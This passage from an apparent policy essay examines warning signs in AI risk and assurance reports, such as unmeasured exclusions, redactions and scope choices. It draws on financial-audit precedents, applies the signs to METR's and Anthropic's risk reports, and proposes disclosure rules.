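A weak control also does not mean that something has gone wrong. Cunningham (2025), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, points out that a company can have weak controls and accurate accounts, or strong controls and misstatements. GAO looked at 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, a sample that does not represent all companies. In 67 of them, the company cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses; in the other 33, it did not cite both. A reader who infers a bad scope from a warning sign, a weak control from the bad scope,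 and actual harm from the weak control can be wrong at each step.

Several warning signs together are more informative if they are independent. Suppose 8% of AI assurance reports are seriously misleading and each sign doubles the odds. A report with two signs then has a 26% chance of being misleading, and one with three has a 41% chance. In practice, signs often share a cause. An underfunded assurance team may leave its exclusions unmeasured, repeat them every year and test models only at release. Those three signs together would be hardly more informative than one.

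The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on how the reader responds to a warning sign. Asking the lender how many people its untested loan model affects takes one email, so a rate of 84% is tolerable. That rate is far too high to justify accusing the lender of deception or refusing to do business with it.

### The signs applied to METR's pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a good document for testing the warning signs because METR published so much about its methods.

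METR's assessment avoids several of these warning signs. METR is an outside organisation, and it examined internal models instead of waiting for a release. It also commented on the redactions, but cautioned that it relied on its own judgement of what was important. The title is broader than the single danger METR assessed, but the subtitle names that danger, and METR openly described the pilot's limits.

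The clearest failure is an exclusion with no stated size. Readers do not know how many companies, if any, withdrew silently. METR probably would not tell a reader who asked, because it had promised confidentiality.

The cut-off date is a borderline case. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after the assessment ended in March and before it was published in May, but staff were already using the model, so the announcement changed less inside the company than it appeared to from outside. METR expected agents to improve substantially within months, so a reader in December 2026 should treat the conclusion as describing only the period assessed.

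Some warning signs could not appear in a pilot. Finding a repeated exclusion, a use no longer in scope or a changed definition requires an earlier edition for comparison. No law required the companies to take part, so there was no decision about applicability to record. A reader would also want to know whether METR looked at the developers' cloud hosts and recently acquired businesses, since a rogue agent could run on their computers too.

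This is a good result for METR overall. The one clear failure is in which companies the report covers, not in what METR found at the four it includes.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 is a harder test of the signs, because its main omission, the human-feedback platforms, is now known. A careful reader in February would have noticed that the only outside review covered a section other than the one on biological weapons, where Anthropic alone had reached the conclusion. That was a reason to ask for a wider review, but nothing in the text suggested that the platforms were missing. Most of the twelve signs depend on an organisation knowing what it has left out, so they are unlikely to reveal an oversight.

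### How organisations would adapt

Once readers start looking for these signs, organisations will try to avoid showing them, as companies have already done in their financial reports. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a dictionary of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors began using software that scored company filings with it. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, a study of corporate disclosure, found that companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads avoided words that the software counted as negative. According to IR Media Group, they did so only after the dictionary came out. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* describes how some companies replace listed words with unlisted synonyms, which improves a filing's score without any improvement in the business.

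Companies can also game the sign that Cohen and colleagues tested, changes in wording between reports. Quartz quotes a member of one team that changed as few words as possible between quarterly reports because it knew that software looked for changes. An AI developer could likewise keep its published definition of a "high-risk system" and rewrite the internal guidance on how staff apply it. A reader comparing the old and new published definitions would find no difference.

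A warning sign is hard to game when an organisation can remove it only by doing the missing work or by making a false statement that somebody could expose. To stop using the acquisition exemption, a company has to let its auditor examine the new business. To show that a supplier's control has been tested, it needs an actual test, and under the inclusive method the supplier has to sign a statement covering its part. An entry in a public register explaining why a rule does not apply is easy to write, but a regulator can punish a company for a false one.

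Companies can easily remove other signs. A company can quote the smallest available measure of an exclusion, as Lamb Weston could have done by giving only the sales figure. It can replace a repeated exclusion with a slightly different one under a new name, or schedule a major release for the week after the cut-off date. It can also find a friendly assessor to comment on its redactions. Rewording a press release is easy too, but it corrects the problem as well as removing the sign. If the lender's home page correctly states that the certificate covers only the chatbot, the loan applicant is better informed, whatever the lender's motive.

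Companies can adapt to a warning sign by fixing the problem it indicates. Jenkins (2018), in *SOX 404*, reported Kravet and colleagues' results on a corporate law website and suggested that companies might want to "think twice" before excluding an acquisition. If a company responded by having the acquisition examined, the warning sign would disappear because the gap had closed.

When fewer companies use an exclusion, those that still do may look more suspicious. In 2007 the PCAOB introduced a standard intended to make audits of internal control cheaper. CPA Practice Advisor reports that companies then became less likely to exclude their acquisitions, and that investors reacted more negatively to those that still did. Carnes and colleagues interpret this as greater demand for assurance when its cost falls. Alternatively, expense may have become a less convincing excuse.

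Supervision also affects behaviour. In 2019 the SEC stopped requiring companies to get its approval before redacting a contract. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022) found that companies then redacted more often. Insiders already traded more after redacted contracts than after unredacted ones, and this difference grew. The paper concludes that at least some of the redacted information mattered to investors.

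A regulator or assessor can slow organisations' adaptation by keeping some checks unpredictable. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming. An assessor could announce that it will examine a few uses outside the proposed scope without saying which. An organisation could still polish its documents, but it would gain less from doing so.

### Three rules that would make the signs easier to see

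Stricter disclosure requirements would leave readers less to infer. Possible rules include requiring organisations to state the size of every exclusion, giving each exclusion an expiry date, and letting the assessor or a regulator set the scope.

| Rule | Signs it would make easier to see | Main cost | Confidentiality problem | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the size of every exclusion | Unmeasured exclusions, dangerous uses that leave the scope | An inventory of all AI systems | Figures could reveal an unreleased model | Choose a flattering measure |
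| Give every exclusion an expiry date | Repeated exclusions, out-of-date conclusions | An examination when the date arrives | Slight | Replace the old exclusion with a new one |
| Let the assessor or a regulator set the scope | Untested suppliers, tests only at release | More examination, and supervision of the assessors | The assessor has to know about everything before choosing | Hire a compliant assessor or lobby the regulator |

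The SEC staff's exemption for acquisitions already combines the first two, with a limit of one year. A size rule for AI would also have to specify the measure, or organisations would pick whichever made the exclusion look smallest. It could require both the number of people affected and the severity score, so that readers could weight them themselves. Writing such a disclosure costs little, but a company that has never listed its AI systems would have to do that first, which would account for most of the expense. This seems a weak objection, because an organisation without a list does not know which systems it is asking others to trust.

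An expiry date puts more pressure on the organisation because it rules out permanent exclusions, even honest ones. Missing the date should also have a consequence. If the lender has not had its loan model examined by then, the assessor could have to say so in the conclusion itself. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. This suits a frontier developer better than a fixed expiry date, since a new internal model can make a conclusion obsolete in a week.

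The SEC staff's version has a loophole that an AI rule could copy by accident. The limit applies to each acquired business separately, so a company that buys a business every year can exclude something from every report without renewing any exclusion. A cap on the total excluded, or a running list of past exclusions, would close the loophole.

Audits of US benefit plans suggest why someone other than the client might set the scope. The law allowed a plan's managers to choose a limited-scope audit, in which the auditor did not have to examine investment information that a bank or insurer had certified. In 2015 the US Department of Labor found major deficiencies in 39% of the plan audits it reviewed, which affected plans with $653 billion in assets and 22.5 million participants and beneficiaries. Journal of Accountancy reported that 80% of the audits in the sample were limited-scope. The figures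 do not give separate deficiency rates for limited-scope and full audits, so they do not show that limited-scope audits were worse. The Department urged Congress to repeal the limited-scope exemption, as did the AICPA, whose members would presumably have earned more from full audits.

Letting the assessor set the scope helps only if the assessor is willing to displease the client. Assessors may also choose a narrow scope themselves, as HireVue said its assessor, ORCAA, did when it wanted to examine a single use case. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope when problems emerge, and would standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors. Manheim and colleagues propose an independent board to set and update audit practice, though they cite cases from the drug industry in which companies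 captured their regulators.

There is evidence that supervision works. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that when inspectors criticised auditors' work more, the auditors reported more genuine internal control failures at their clients, and audit fees rose.

Cost is the strongest objection to letting an outsider set the scope. GAO found that when companies lost their exemption from an auditor's report on controls, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and generally levelled off the following year. The sample does not represent the whole market, but GAO also found that compliance is proportionally more burdensome for small companies. A start-up with one chatbot could reasonably object to paying for an assessor to search the whole business.

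US financial regulators currently give this objection a lot of weight. In May 2026 the SEC proposed changes that would by default exempt about 81% of the domestic companies analysed from needing an auditor's report on their controls, according to Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its present form. If the SEC adopts it, many more investors will have only management's word about those controls, even at fairly large companies. For AI, severity would be a better basis than company size for deciding who needs an outside scope.

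Confidentiality is a more serious problem for the size rule. If a developer had to report that 3,000 employees use an unexamined model, it would reveal that the model exists and that staff find it useful. The developer could instead publish a range, delay the figure by a few months, or give the details only to a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar approach for audit reports, with a redacted version for the public and the full text for the board and sometimes a regulator.

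Someone should still check the claim that information is secret. The 2022 study of redacted contracts calls the SEC's two conditions inherently contradictory, because information that could damage a company if competitors saw it will often matter to investors too. An AI developer that withholds the size of an exclusion similarly claims that the figure would help its rivals but that readers do not need it. An assessor who has seen the figure can judge whether that is true and report the conclusion.
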